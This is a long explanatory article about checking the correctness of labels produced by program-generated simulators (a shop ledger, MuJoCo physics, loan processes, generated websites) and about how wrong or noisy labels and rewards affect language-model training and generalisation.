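Mismatched draws add noise to the estimated average effect of a vaccine on the whole population, but over many seeds the estimate is still right. A label such as "the vaccine prevents 12 infections on average" can therefore be accurate if the program uses enough runs, but more runs cannot fix a label about what would have happened to one person in one run.

Someone also has to decide which events count as the same in both histories. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient whose appointment goes to a different but equally infectious health worker in the changed history. If the random number belongs to the appointment, the patient's outcome stays the same. If it belongs to the patient and worker as a pair, the new pair gets a new number, and the outcome may change. Buffalo and colleagues consider both options coherent and argue that software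 cannot choose between them automatically. Someone must make a similar decision for the shop: whether E4 is still a copy once E2 is gone, or becomes the delivery itself.

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues tied every random quantity in their loan and pharmacy processes to a particular case, step and visit, and printed the values in the document. Suppose the value printed for one loan decision is 0.45, and the application takes route A if the value is below 0.60. If a question lowers that threshold to 0.30, the application takes route B instead, and a reader can work out the consequences. Such questions therefore have one definite answer, though generated programs still got some of them wrong. Printing the values also makes the task less realistic, because a real business does not know them in advance.

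### Physics in small steps

A program can track a shop's stock without rounding because stock changes in whole units at separate moments, but a falling ball moves continuously, so a simulator usually has to approximate its path in small steps. MuJoCo, a physics engine used in robotics, simulates moving objects deterministically, according to the *Simulation* page of its documentation. At each step, it computes the objects' accelerations, and a numerical integrator then advances the simulation by a short time interval. The user can choose both the integrator and the length of the interval.

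Euler's method, a simple version of one such integrator, treats velocity as constant during each step. A ball dropped from rest falls 4.9 metres in one second if gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared and there is no air resistance. Euler's method gives 4.41 metres with steps of a tenth of a second, an error of 10%, and 4.851 metres with steps of a hundredth of a second, an error of 1%. Both numbers are exact as program outputs, because rerunning the program reproduces them perfectly, but neither is the correct distance. Better integrators reduce the error, but not always for long. According to MuJoCo's documentation, small differences grow exponentially in many physical systems, so nearly identical runs soon diverge.

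The forces are approximations too. The *Computation* page of MuJoCo's documentation describes the engine's "soft" contacts and the rigid contacts in other engines as "different approximations to physical reality". In MuJoCo, for example, an object has to lift very slightly before it starts to slide, which is realistic for soft surfaces but a flaw for hard ones.

In April 2026, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Lambda described Sim2Reason, a system that uses MuJoCo to produce training labels, in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*. Sim2Reason assembles random scenes from ready-made parts, such as blocks, pulleys, springs, slopes and rockets, and allows only connections that make physical sense. MuJoCo runs each scene while the system records quantities such as velocity, energy and the tension in strings.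 A template then asks for one quantity of one object at one moment, such as the velocity of block A after 3 seconds. Other templates hide one of the masses and ask for its value, or replace the numbers with symbols, but the main training runs used only the plain numerical questions.

Some simulations go off course. A block may hit a pulley or slide off the end of a slope, which the question's text does not mention. MuJoCo's numbers after the collision are still its exact output, but they no longer answer the problem in the text. The system therefore looks for sudden spikes in acceleration. It takes the average $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ over a short window starting at time $t$, and cuts the recording there if any acceleration $a_i$ in the window satisfies

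$$|a_i - \mu_t| \ge 5\sigma_t.$$

Questions then cover only the part before the cut.

During training, an answer earns the reward if it is within 5% of the recorded value. If the recorded fall is 4.851 metres, any answer from about 4.61 to 5.09 is accepted, including the correct 4.9. Answers reached by faulty reasoning can also earn the reward. For example, ignoring a 0.1 kg weight on top of a 4 kg block overestimates the block's acceleration under a given force by only 2.5%, so the answer still earns the full reward. The margin also shrinks as the recorded value approaches zero. If rounding leaves a stationary block with a recorded velocity of 0.001 metres per second, the correct answer, 0, falls outside the margin.

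The team also removed questions that had correct labels but could easily be answered correctly using wrong physics. In one example, a block rests on a movable wedge, and a solver who wrongly treats the two as a single object still gets the right number. To find such cases, the system removes one part of the scene at a time, or locks a joint, and reruns the simulation. If any change leaves the answer the same, the system discards the question. This removed about 15% of the questions.

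The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved much more when trained with the filter. Its score on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad rose from 5.68% to 7.14% without the filter and to 13.15% with it. The test has only 77 questions, so these scores correspond to about four, five or six, and ten correct answers. Even so, the comparison suggests that a fully correct label can still reward a model for learning the wrong thing.

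### Transfer to problems from outside the simulator

A model trained on labels that are exact only under a program's rules might learn those rules and nothing more. Sim2Reason offers a test of this because it trained models on simulated questions and then evaluated them on problems written by people, including Olympiad problems from 1967 to 2025. Most of the models trained on about 6,400 simulated questions, and none trained on real physics problems.

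| Model | Before training | After training | Extra correct answers out of 77, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 13.2% | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% | 15.1% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.1% | 20.5% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8% | 25.2% | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 3 |

None of these gains is strong evidence by itself. A score of around 20% on 77 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and Qwen2.5-32B gained 5.4 points. All five models improved, which strengthens the evidence, though they all answered the same 77 questions. They also all improved by 1.8 to 7.6 points on 512 mechanics problems from an Indian textbook. On mechanics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, Qwen2.5-32B rose from 34.4% to 52.3%.

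Training also improved results on situations that the simulated scenes did not cover. For example, Sim2Reason's existing parts cannot represent a rocket leaving a planet near a star. Qwen2.5-32B failed a problem about this in all eight attempts before training and solved it in four of eight afterwards.

These results are a reasonable answer to the sceptic's objection. Training can help only if the labels reward sound reasoning more often than unsound reasoning, and a label that is off by 1% can do that. A model that learns to add perpendicular velocities correctly, or to track where energy goes, can use those skills in problems that MuJoCo never simulated.

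It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the physics. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on a public set of mathematics problems instead, it scored 9.98% on the Olympiad questions, a gain more than half as large as the one from simulated physics. Training on the simulator also raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on a general mathematics test from 78.4% to 82.8%. Practice at long calculations may therefore explain a good part of the results. The training method also mattered, since fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on 200,000 worked solutions that stronger models wrote for simulated questions lowered its Olympiad score from 19.8% to 15.9%.

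Olympiad problems are also idealised. They often assume massless strings and frictionless pulleys, and their official answers follow from textbook mechanics. Success on them shows that MuJoCo's rules are close enough to the textbook's to be useful for training. Predicting the behaviour of a real pulley, with a rope that stretches and a bearing that sticks, would be a further test. Prabhudesai and colleagues caution that simulated training data may reflect assumptions that do not hold in the real world.

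Better scores also don't guarantee that any particular label is correct. If the simulator handled friction wrongly for blocks on rough slopes but got every other type of scene right, a model could learn the wrong answers for those blocks and still improve on the Olympiad questions overall.

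## What acceptance tests show about a generated program

A fault like the one with rough slopes does the least harm if someone finds it before the simulator labels any data, so teams that generate simulators test each program and use only those that pass. Zhao and colleagues kept an EvolveScaler simulator if it ran successfully on a sample of random seeds, stayed within the limits in its specification, reached the same state on replay, and produced a checklist that agreed with its reference answer. Annotators also inspected a sample of the data. Other teams compare a program's output with recorded outcomes or with a second program's output, or they change an input and check how the output changes.

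A program that passes may still be wrong, and how likely that is depends on which faults the tests could have exposed.

### Seven tests on one faulty program

Take the shop program whose author left out the rule about duplicates. It ends the five-event history at 16 instead of 11.

| Test | Does it expose the missing rule? | Faults it is good at finding |
|---|---|---|
| Running on many seeds | No, the program runs normally | Crashes and endless loops |
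| Checking invariants | No, a stock of 16 breaks no limit | Impossible states, such as negative stock |
| Replay | No, the second run also ends at 16 | Hidden randomness |
| Reproducing recorded history | Only if the records include a duplicate | Wrong rules that affected past outcomes |
| Comparing with a second program | Yes, unless its author forgot the same rule | Slips that only one author made |
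| Changing an input | Yes, if the change adds a duplicate | Inputs that the code ignores or mishandles |
| Human audit | Only if a sampled example has a duplicate and the reviewer works it through | Anything a person can check by hand |

Running a program on many seeds gives rare events a chance to occur. If one event in 1,000 is a retraction of a retraction, a set of 100 histories with 7 events each has about a 50% chance of containing none, while 100 histories with 1,200 events each will almost certainly contain many. But the run fails only if the code crashes or gets stuck on such an event, so code that records a wrong number without raising an error still passes.

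An invariant is a condition that every state must satisfy. Zhao and colleagues write each one as a function that must not exceed zero:

$$g_r(s_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for every rule } r$$

For the rule that stock cannot be negative, $g$ is minus the stock. A sale of 20 units from a stock of 12 would leave −8, so $g$ would be 8 and the program must refuse the sale. A stricter invariant might require the stock to equal the opening stock plus deliveries minus sales. The faulty program also satisfies this invariant, because its ledger lists E4 as a second delivery and 10 + 5 + 5 − 4 is 16.

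The quality of an invariant also depends on who writes it. If the same model writes the program and its tests, one misreading can end up in both. Model-written tests can also be defective in other ways. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic scoring, reports that 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to repair weak test suites were defective.

Replay exposes programs that depend on something outside the event history, such as the computer's clock. Labels from such programs are not reproducible. Replay cannot detect a wrong rule, because the program applies the same rule both times. EvolveScaler's comparison of the checklist with the reference answer has a similar weakness, because both come from the same replayed state and would both contain the incorrect 16.

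A second program is a much better test of the rules. Suppose two programs each get 2% of histories wrong for unrelated reasons. Both are wrong on only 0.04% of histories, and even then they usually give different wrong answers. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues checked the code behind their reference answers for loan and pharmacy processes against a separate program written from the specification alone. The two programs agreed on 566 scenarios and all 240 test questions. The calculation doesn't hold if the two programs share a cause of error, such as an ambiguous sentence in the specification.

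A tester can find a fault without knowing the right answer by changing an input and checking a relation that must hold between the two outputs. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. If the shop opens with 5 more units, it should end this history with 5 more. If someone adds another copy of E2, the final stock should stay the same. The faulty program fails this second check because its output rises from 16 to 21. However, a program that always starts one unit too low would pass both checks, because all its outputs are off by the same amount.

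The same method works on the function that compares a model's answer with the label. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) applies metamorphic testing to automatic answer checkers. If the reference answer is 1/2, a checker should also accept 0.5, and a rejection is certainly an error, with no human judgment needed. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of such rewritten answers. A poor checker can therefore reject correct responses even when the simulator is correct.

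### What 117 clean examples show

More than twenty annotators checked the logical consistency of EvolveScaler's data and found no errors in a random sample of 117 examples. That does not mean the error rate is zero. If a share $q$ of all examples were wrong, a random sample of 117 would contain none of them with probability $(1-q)^{117}$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/117} \approx 2.5\%$$

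Based on the audit, up to nearly 890 of the 35,100 training examples could be wrong, though the true number may well be zero.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to about 5%, or nearly 1,800 examples. Reviewers could plausibly miss errors in the longest histories, where checking one label by hand means following about 1,200 events.

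The bound also describes the whole collection, and is much looser for any part of it. EvolveScaler has equal numbers of examples at its five difficulty levels, and about 9% of its questions are counterfactual. A random sample of 117 would therefore include roughly the following:

| Group | Examples in the group | Expected in the sample | Upper bound if none are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training examples | 35,100 | 117 | 2.5% |
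| Longest histories | 7,020 | 23 | 12% |
| Counterfactual questions | about 3,200 | 11 | 24% |
| One simulator | 300 | 1 | 95% |

The last row matters most, because a wrong rule affects one simulator at a time. Suppose one of the 117 simulators gets all 300 of its labels wrong. Those labels are only 0.85% of the collection, and a random sample of 117 examples would include none of them 37% of the time. The bound of 2.5% would still be true, but we couldn't use it to locate the errors.

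Taking exactly one example from each simulator would guarantee that the audit includes an example from the one that is always wrong. But it would probably miss a simulator that fails only on histories with a duplicate. If those histories are 10% of its examples, the simulator has a 90% chance of passing. Taking many examples from a few simulators would be worse. If the audit took nine examples from each of 13 simulators, and each simulator were either entirely right or entirely wrong, it would contain only 13 independent observations, and the upper bound would be about 21%.

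### Programs that reproduce history but fail on changes

EvolveScaler's worlds are invented, so there are no outside records to compare them with. For a simulator of a real or documented process, a natural test is whether it reproduces what happened. In November 2026, Abdul-Muumin and colleagues measured how much this test misses and introduced Vouch, a software library for finding the remaining errors.

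Five language models wrote programs from documents about loan applications, pharmacy orders, factory production and jobs on a computer cluster. Each document contained the rules of the process and records of past runs. Of 101 attempts, 86 produced programs that were accepted. These programs were then tested on what-if questions about new runs, such as when a loan application would have finished if one worker had been away for a morning.

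One loan program shows how a history check can fail. Every applicant in the records took exactly one day to complete a form. The program read each applicant's time from the records, then ignored it and used one day for everyone. It reproduced every recorded outcome on all four runs and got a perfect score on its platform's acceptance test. But when it was tested with an applicant who finished the form in one second, the timing it predicted was a full day late. Comparisons with past outcomes could not have exposed the fault, because the time never varied in the records.

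Vouch accepts or rejects the program's answer to each question separately. A language model first turns the question into a structured change, such as "one technician is unavailable from 8:00 to 12:00", and Vouch checks that the people, steps and times in this change exist in the document. The program must then exactly reproduce the recorded outcomes of the run the question is about, and pass metamorphic tests for that kind of change. If a technician is away, for example, no task may start with that technician during those hours. If a question changes how long a step takes, Vouch changes the duration of the same kind of step for another case and checks that the output changes and that nothing earlier moves.

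Vouch marks an answer as trusted only if at least one test that uses the changed input passes and none fails. It never compares the answer with a correct one. It also stores each failure so it can refuse later questions about the same kind of change to the same part of the process.

Two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, wrote 62 of the 86 programs. Their results varied a great deal between the three platforms:

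| Platform | Programs | Wrong answers from accepted programs | Left after the history check | Left after Vouch | Share of questions Vouch answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTF-Tools | 24 | 243 | 202 | 0 | 70.5% |
| DEVS-Gen | 22 | 34 | 5 | 5 | 78.2% |
| Coding agent | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.9% |
| All three | 62 | 277 | 207 | 5 | 80.1% |

These programs gave 277 wrong answers, 4.4% of their total. The history check removed only a quarter of them. Vouch removed all but five, though it also rejected 430 of 6,075 correct answers. Most of the benefit came from OTF-Tools, which compiles documents into reusable simulators.

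The coding agent's programs made no errors, even though their acceptance test was the weakest of the three. The agent wrote each simulator and ran it once on an example, which showed only that the program ran. A weak test therefore does not imply a bad program. Because the programs made no errors, Vouch could only lose correct answers on this platform.

Only 19 of the 62 programs gave any wrong answers, and 195 of the 277 errors followed a change to routing probabilities, which determine how often a case takes each route through the process. One loan question asked when a particular application would end if 30% of cases went one way at a decision point and 70% went the other. The correct answer was 207,014 seconds, or about 57 hours. All six of the Claude-built OTF-Tools programs for this process returned the recorded time of 47,253 seconds, about 13 hours, because they did not use the new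 probabilities. They had all passed the history check because those probabilities never changed in the records.

Vouch caught this by looking at another application. Given the random number printed in the document for that application, the new probabilities required it to take the other route, but none of the six programs rerouted it.

The example also shows that comparing programs with one another can miss errors. The six builds were independent, but they came from the same platform and two related models, and all six made the same mistake, so a vote among them would have unanimously supported the wrong answer.

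Changing an input at random was not enough either. A simpler version of Vouch, with tests not chosen to fit the question, left 205 wrong answers, almost as many as the history check did. The useful tests were the ones people had written for particular changes, such as the rule about routes, so faults of a kind nobody anticipated could still pass.

Haiku, the smaller of the two language models used to judge answers, was less reliable than Vouch. It read the rules, the program and the answer for 2,028 questions. The answers Vouch accepted included 3 wrong ones, while an equal number of the answers Haiku was most confident in included 20. Sonnet accepted no wrong answers in a sample of 101, but at most four answers in that sample were wrong, so the comparison is weak. In another setup, Haiku could run the program before deciding, but did so for only 41.8% of the questions.

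### When the rules change

A program can also become wrong after it has passed every test. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues added a member to one group of workers in the loan and pharmacy processes, stated the change in the document, and reused the old programs. The programs still answered 93.9% of the questions, and 47.1% of those answers were wrong.

The history check worked well here. Every program failed to reproduce the runs recorded under the new rules, so Vouch answered none of the questions, which was safe but not very useful. A simpler method accepted a program's answer only when it matched the one Haiku gave after reading the document. It answered 47.4% of the questions with no errors. When the team reworded the rules without changing their meaning, Vouch reran its tests and kept 72.1% of the answers, none of them wrong. The history check kept 77.5%, including 35 wrong answers.

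A simulator is therefore accepted for only one version of the rules. If the shop starts taking returns and someone adds them to the specification, passing the old tests no longer shows that the program follows the specification.

### From wrong answers to wrong labels

The programs in this study answered questions and did not label training data, so any conclusion about training is an inference. The inference is fairly small, because an answer computed by a program can also be used as a label. If someone had used the six loan programs to label questions about routing, many of the training examples would have implied that changing the odds has no effect.

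The percentages do not apply to other projects. Some of the faults in the loan programs may have no equivalent in EvolveScaler, because its counterfactual questions remove events instead of changing a probability and use the same update rule as its ordinary questions. But EvolveScaler's published acceptance tests do not include metamorphic tests, and a random audit with about eleven counterfactual questions is too small to show that the faults are rare.

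### Generated websites with impossible tasks

A related study, *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026), did look at how faulty environments affect training. It examined 500 websites that a language model had generated for training agents. The sites covered six areas, including shopping, banking and healthcare, and came with 6,842 tasks. Each site had pages, a database, and a condition for deciding whether the agent had completed each task. The team looked for a sequence of actions, up to a limited length, that would complete each task. Only 48.6% of the tasks had one.

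The sites' individual pages looked plausible, but they often did not work together. A link to the checkout might lead nowhere, or a product might cost 49 dollars in a list and 59 on its own page. On average, a site had 12.4 defects, 4.9 of which made a task impossible to complete.

Simple rules for finding broken links, unreachable pages and badly formed data raised the share of feasible tasks to only 53.2%. Most of the remaining problems involved whole workflows, such as a form with no submit button. The team then combined these rules with four language-model checkers, including one that tried to carry out the tasks, and repaired the faults they found. This raised the share to 94.8%.

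That figure partly reflects the method's stopping rule, which was to continue repairs until the checker could find a way to complete each task. People's success rate is a more independent measure, and it rose from 36.9% on the original sites to 91.4% on the repaired ones.

Small agents also learned more from the repaired sites. On WebShop, an outside test of online shopping, an agent trained on the original sites succeeded 29.6% of the time, and one trained with the full method succeeded 43.8% of the time. Part of the gain came from a more detailed reward. An agent trained on the repaired sites with a reward only for finishing the task scored 37.2%.

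Zhang and colleagues then put defects back into repaired sites to see which ones mattered. Bad content, such as placeholder text or a price of "TBD", was the most common problem in the original sites but usually did little harm. Missing buttons and unreachable forms were rarer but did the most harm, because they made every attempt fail whatever the agent did. Counting defects would therefore be a poor acceptance test. In a text simulator, the equivalent fault is a question whose label no reader could work out, such as the pending-material count that needed a missing starting value.

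### Random errors in training

An impossible task gives a model nothing to learn from, but a wrong label can teach it something false. The harm depends heavily on whether the errors follow a pattern.

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and wrongly rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$, whatever the question or answer. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward the model receives. Gupta and Joshi give the average reward as

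$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*.$$

The factor in brackets, $J$, is how much more reward a right answer receives on average than a wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect checker. If both error rates are 20%, $J$ is 0.6, so training still moves in the right direction but with a weaker signal. If both are 50%, $J$ is 0 and the model has nothing to learn from.

Experiments mostly agree with this. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which a model with 7 billion parameters started at 4.82% on a mathematics test. It reached 75.85% after training with correct rewards and 72.02% after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. However, models differ in how many reversed rewards they tolerate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

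The formula is misleading for a faulty simulator. If duplicates affect 2.5% of the labels in a collection, $J$ averaged over the whole collection is still about 0.97. On the affected histories, however, a response of 11 gets no reward and a response of 16 gets the full reward, so training pushes the model towards counting duplicates.

Supervised fine-tuning has the same problem, because it pushes the model towards the frequencies in its labels. The right answer is still the model's most likely response if most labels for a type of question are right and the rest are scattered over many wrong values, but the model learns a wrong rule if every label follows it.

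### Repeated errors in training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference on sums of three to six decimal numbers, where the correct answer is certain. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, for 500 steps of reinforcement learning. With a perfect checker, both models improved from about 20% correct answers to about 90%. The researchers then introduced errors into the checker and used a correct copy to measure the models' true performance.

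| Planted error | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Random errors, at rates of 20% or 50% | Slower learning, with a similar final score |
| Always rejecting right answers of a certain form | Slower learning, with a similar final score |
| Accepting wrong answers close to the right one | Improvement stops early |
| Accepting wrong answers that share some other feature | Improvement stops early, or performance collapses |

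Consistently rejecting some right answers did little lasting damage because the models learned to express right answers in a form the checker accepted. Consistently accepting wrong ones did more. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50, so the reward barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In their summary of the experiments, Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with one consistent error and 0.6% with another.

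The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted wrong answers within a margin on either side of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the model trained with it ended up worse, probably because the errors pushed its answers in one direction. The margins were 10% and 100% of the right answer, wider than the 5% that Sim2Reason allowed in its physics questions, so the result may not hold there.

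Using the correct checker on one step in ten mostly kept improvement from stopping early, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. This suggests mixing examples from an independently checked source with those from the simulator, although a few may not be enough if the fault is severe.

While these experiments planted errors in the checker, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, planted them in the training text, which is closer to fine-tuning on wrong labels. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, including arithmetic, factoring and equations. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The mistakes were random in one training set, while in the other a single false rule produced the same mistake in every problem of a given type.

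Krestnikov measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution, compared with all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the consistent rule. The second score is below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were shorter, which makes them more probable. When the models wrote their own solutions to test problems, 52.8% were correct after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on consistent ones.

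So the model partly filtered out the random errors but showed no preference between the correct rule and the false one. Tests on models with up to 3 billion parameters found the same contrast. The preference for correct solutions over random errors was modest, and on this measure it was absent in the smaller models of the main experiment. Models did prefer correct solutions to those produced by one other false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation. Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that models reject false rules more strongly the more complicated they are.

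A faulty simulator is in one way a harder case than Krestnikov's, where the models were given both a correct and a wrong solution to every problem. A model trained on the faulty shop program would be given only the wrong label for histories with duplicates, unless another source contradicted it. The text states that duplicates do not count, which might help a model that can already follow such instructions, but training would reward the model for ignoring that statement.

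Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Average scores on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The true effect of wrong labels may be larger, because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels turned out to be correct.

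### A case where repeated errors did little harm

Not every repeated error spreads. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks and fixed the main comparison before collecting the data. One group of runs used the tasks' original tests as the reward, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred extra tests per task. Some wrong programs passed the original tests every time.

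These errors raised the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, however, the model trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the other model, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the difference. The wrongly accepted programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. About half of these programs contained real mistakes, and the rest failed the extra tests for other reasons.

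Zhang's result is good evidence that a repeated error need not damage a model's general ability, at least in small models over 400 training steps. It is weaker evidence about a simulator with a missing rule. The original tests still rewarded correct programs, but the faulty shop rejects the correct answer. Many of the testing errors were also specific to one task, whereas counting duplicates is a simple method that works on every history the faulty shop generates, and perhaps on those of other simulators with the same fault.

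A small check before training showed where the errors would occur. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and recorded which ones passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The ranking of tasks by how often this happened closely matched their ranking by wrongly rewarded programs during training, with a correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. A team with a second version of a simulator could run a similar check by generating a few histories for each rule, comparing the two versions' labels, and reading the code wherever they disagree.

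## What agreement with the simulator shows about a model's behaviour

Suppose checks like these have removed every error from a simulator's labels. Suppose also that a model trained on those labels is tested on 10,000 new questions from the same simulator and answers them all correctly.

This test measures output agreement, which is how often the model's answer matches the label on questions from a particular distribution:

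$$A_D = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[M(x) = y(x)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's answer to question $x$, $y(x)$ is the label, and $D$ is the distribution of questions. The generator's settings determine $D$, including how long the histories are, how often each kind of event occurs and what the questions ask.

The same model's agreement with the simulator can vary widely between settings. For example, the model that counts only the shop's last delivery and last sale agrees 100% of the time if every history consists of one delivery and one sale, but much less often if histories contain several sales or a retraction.

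### What 10,000 correct answers prove

The formula from the audit of EvolveScaler's labels also works for a model's answers. If the model answers $n$ independent questions from $D$ without a mistake, the formula gives a 95% upper bound on its error rate $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 10,000 questions, the bound is 0.03%. It holds for any model, and nobody has to know how the model works.

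However, a model with an error rate below 0.03% can still get one kind of question wrong every time. If that kind occurs once in a million questions, the probability that a test of 10,000 contains none of them is $0.999999^{10{,}000}$, or about 99%.

| Questions, all answered correctly | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million case |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 99.95% |
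| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5% |

The bound applies only to a model chosen before the test. Suppose a team saves 100 versions of a model during training, and each is wrong on 0.05% of questions. Any one version has less than a 1% chance of answering 10,000 questions perfectly, but if their errors are unrelated, there is a 49% chance that at least one does. If the team picks that version because of its perfect score, the bound of 0.03% is false. The team can fix this by testing the chosen version again on new questions, which a simulator can easily supply.

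As in the audit, the questions also have to be independent. If the 10,000 questions cover only 100 histories, they may provide only as much evidence as 100 independent questions, which would make the bound about 3%.

Even when both conditions hold, the bound is an average over $D$. It is loose for rare inputs and does not cover histories or questions the generator never produces.

### Rare inputs

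If one event in 1,000 in the shop is a retraction of a retraction, about 70 of 10,000 seven-event histories contain one. If the model answers all 70 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for those histories is about 4%, far above the overall bound of 0.03%.

The simulator can fix this by producing 10,000 histories that all contain such an event, but only if someone thinks of the case first. A combination that nobody has thought of appears in the tests only by chance.

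*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* shows that a program can match every example it is checked against and still get many others wrong, although the experiment tested programs and not trained models. Language models saw records of what happened in a small simulated world, without its rules, and had to write a program that reproduced them. The system accepted a program only if it matched every record. On a separate test that covered all the branches of the rules, the accepted program from a 7-billion-parameter model got only 43% right, and a 30-billion-parameter model's program got 33%. A program written from the rules themselves got 100%. The paper attributes the gap to the records, which did not contain enough informative cases to determine the rules.

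### Longer histories and new kinds of event

A model can agree perfectly with the simulator within the generator's range and not at all just outside it. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to track five coloured balls. Each example gives five characters one ball each and lists a series of swaps, and the model must predict who has which ball at the end. A program replays the swaps to compute the label.

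Training used 2 to 10 swaps. Some networks had a fixed number of layers, while others were recurrent, applying the same layer once for each swap. The team also varied how the text represented the swaps. Four designs correctly answered all 500 test questions in the training range, which puts their error rates there below 0.6%.

| Design | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven fixed layers, one symbol per swap | 100% | 28.1% | 0% |
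| Recurrent, one symbol per swap | 100% | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Recurrent, one symbol per swap, with numbered positions | 100% | 18.0% | 0% |
| Recurrent, several symbols per swap, with numbered positions | 100% | 0.3% | 0% |

The test within the training range could not distinguish these four designs, but on slightly longer histories one was right about 90% of the time and another was almost never right.

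These networks were tiny and answered without writing out their working, so larger models may do better. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces *StateBench*, a test that changes the values of variables up to 64,000 times. The paper reports results for networks with 275 million parameters, trained on 8 to 256 changes. A recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet remained perfect up to 64,000 changes when the changes set a variable to a new value or added to it. When variables could also swap values, the same design was perfect within the training range but deteriorated beyond it. Networks can therefore do well on much longer histories, but a perfect score within the training range does not show whether they will.

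Current commercial models, which were not trained for the test, have a similar limit. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and two others did well on problems where each change only set a new value. On problems with additions or swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once the text reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

Questions can differ from the training data in ways other than length. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, studied a task in which a model is given 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and must write a short arithmetic program that reproduces them. They listed about 7 million programs and measured how similar they were, first by the structure of the code and then by the shape of the curve it produces. For each measure, they trained models on programs from the central 80% of the collection, then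 tested them on new programs from the centre and from the outer 20%.

| What was unfamiliar in the outer programs | Success on central programs | Success on outer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the code | 18.8% | 13.0% |
| Shape of the curve | 13.1% | 13.1% |

Unfamiliar code structures cut the success rate by about 30%, while unfamiliar curves made no difference. Apparently the models could produce new behaviour from familiar kinds of code but had more trouble writing new kinds of code. Part of the drop may also have come from the outer programs being harder. Larger models did better overall, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar code structures remained.

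Changing only how often different programs appeared had an even larger effect. A model trained on a sample that emphasised varied curves solved 30.5% of test problems chosen in the same way, but only about 10% of those chosen in two other ways. A model trained on a sample with varied code and varied curves solved about 19% in all three tests. Voigt and colleagues used small models without written reasoning, so the exact losses may not apply to larger ones. But the results show that a score can depend heavily on the mix of questions, even when no question is of a new kind.

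The simulator cannot label new kinds of event, such as customer returns in the shop, until someone extends the specification and the code. Until then, there are no labels to compare with the model's answers about those events.

### Predicting orbits without giving the right forces

A simulator's state can be used to answer many questions, but a model may have been trained on only one of them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the consequences for a model of planetary motion. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones.

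The predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. One step ahead, their average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

The same simulated state also determines the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its star, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of this force. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that its predictions followed.

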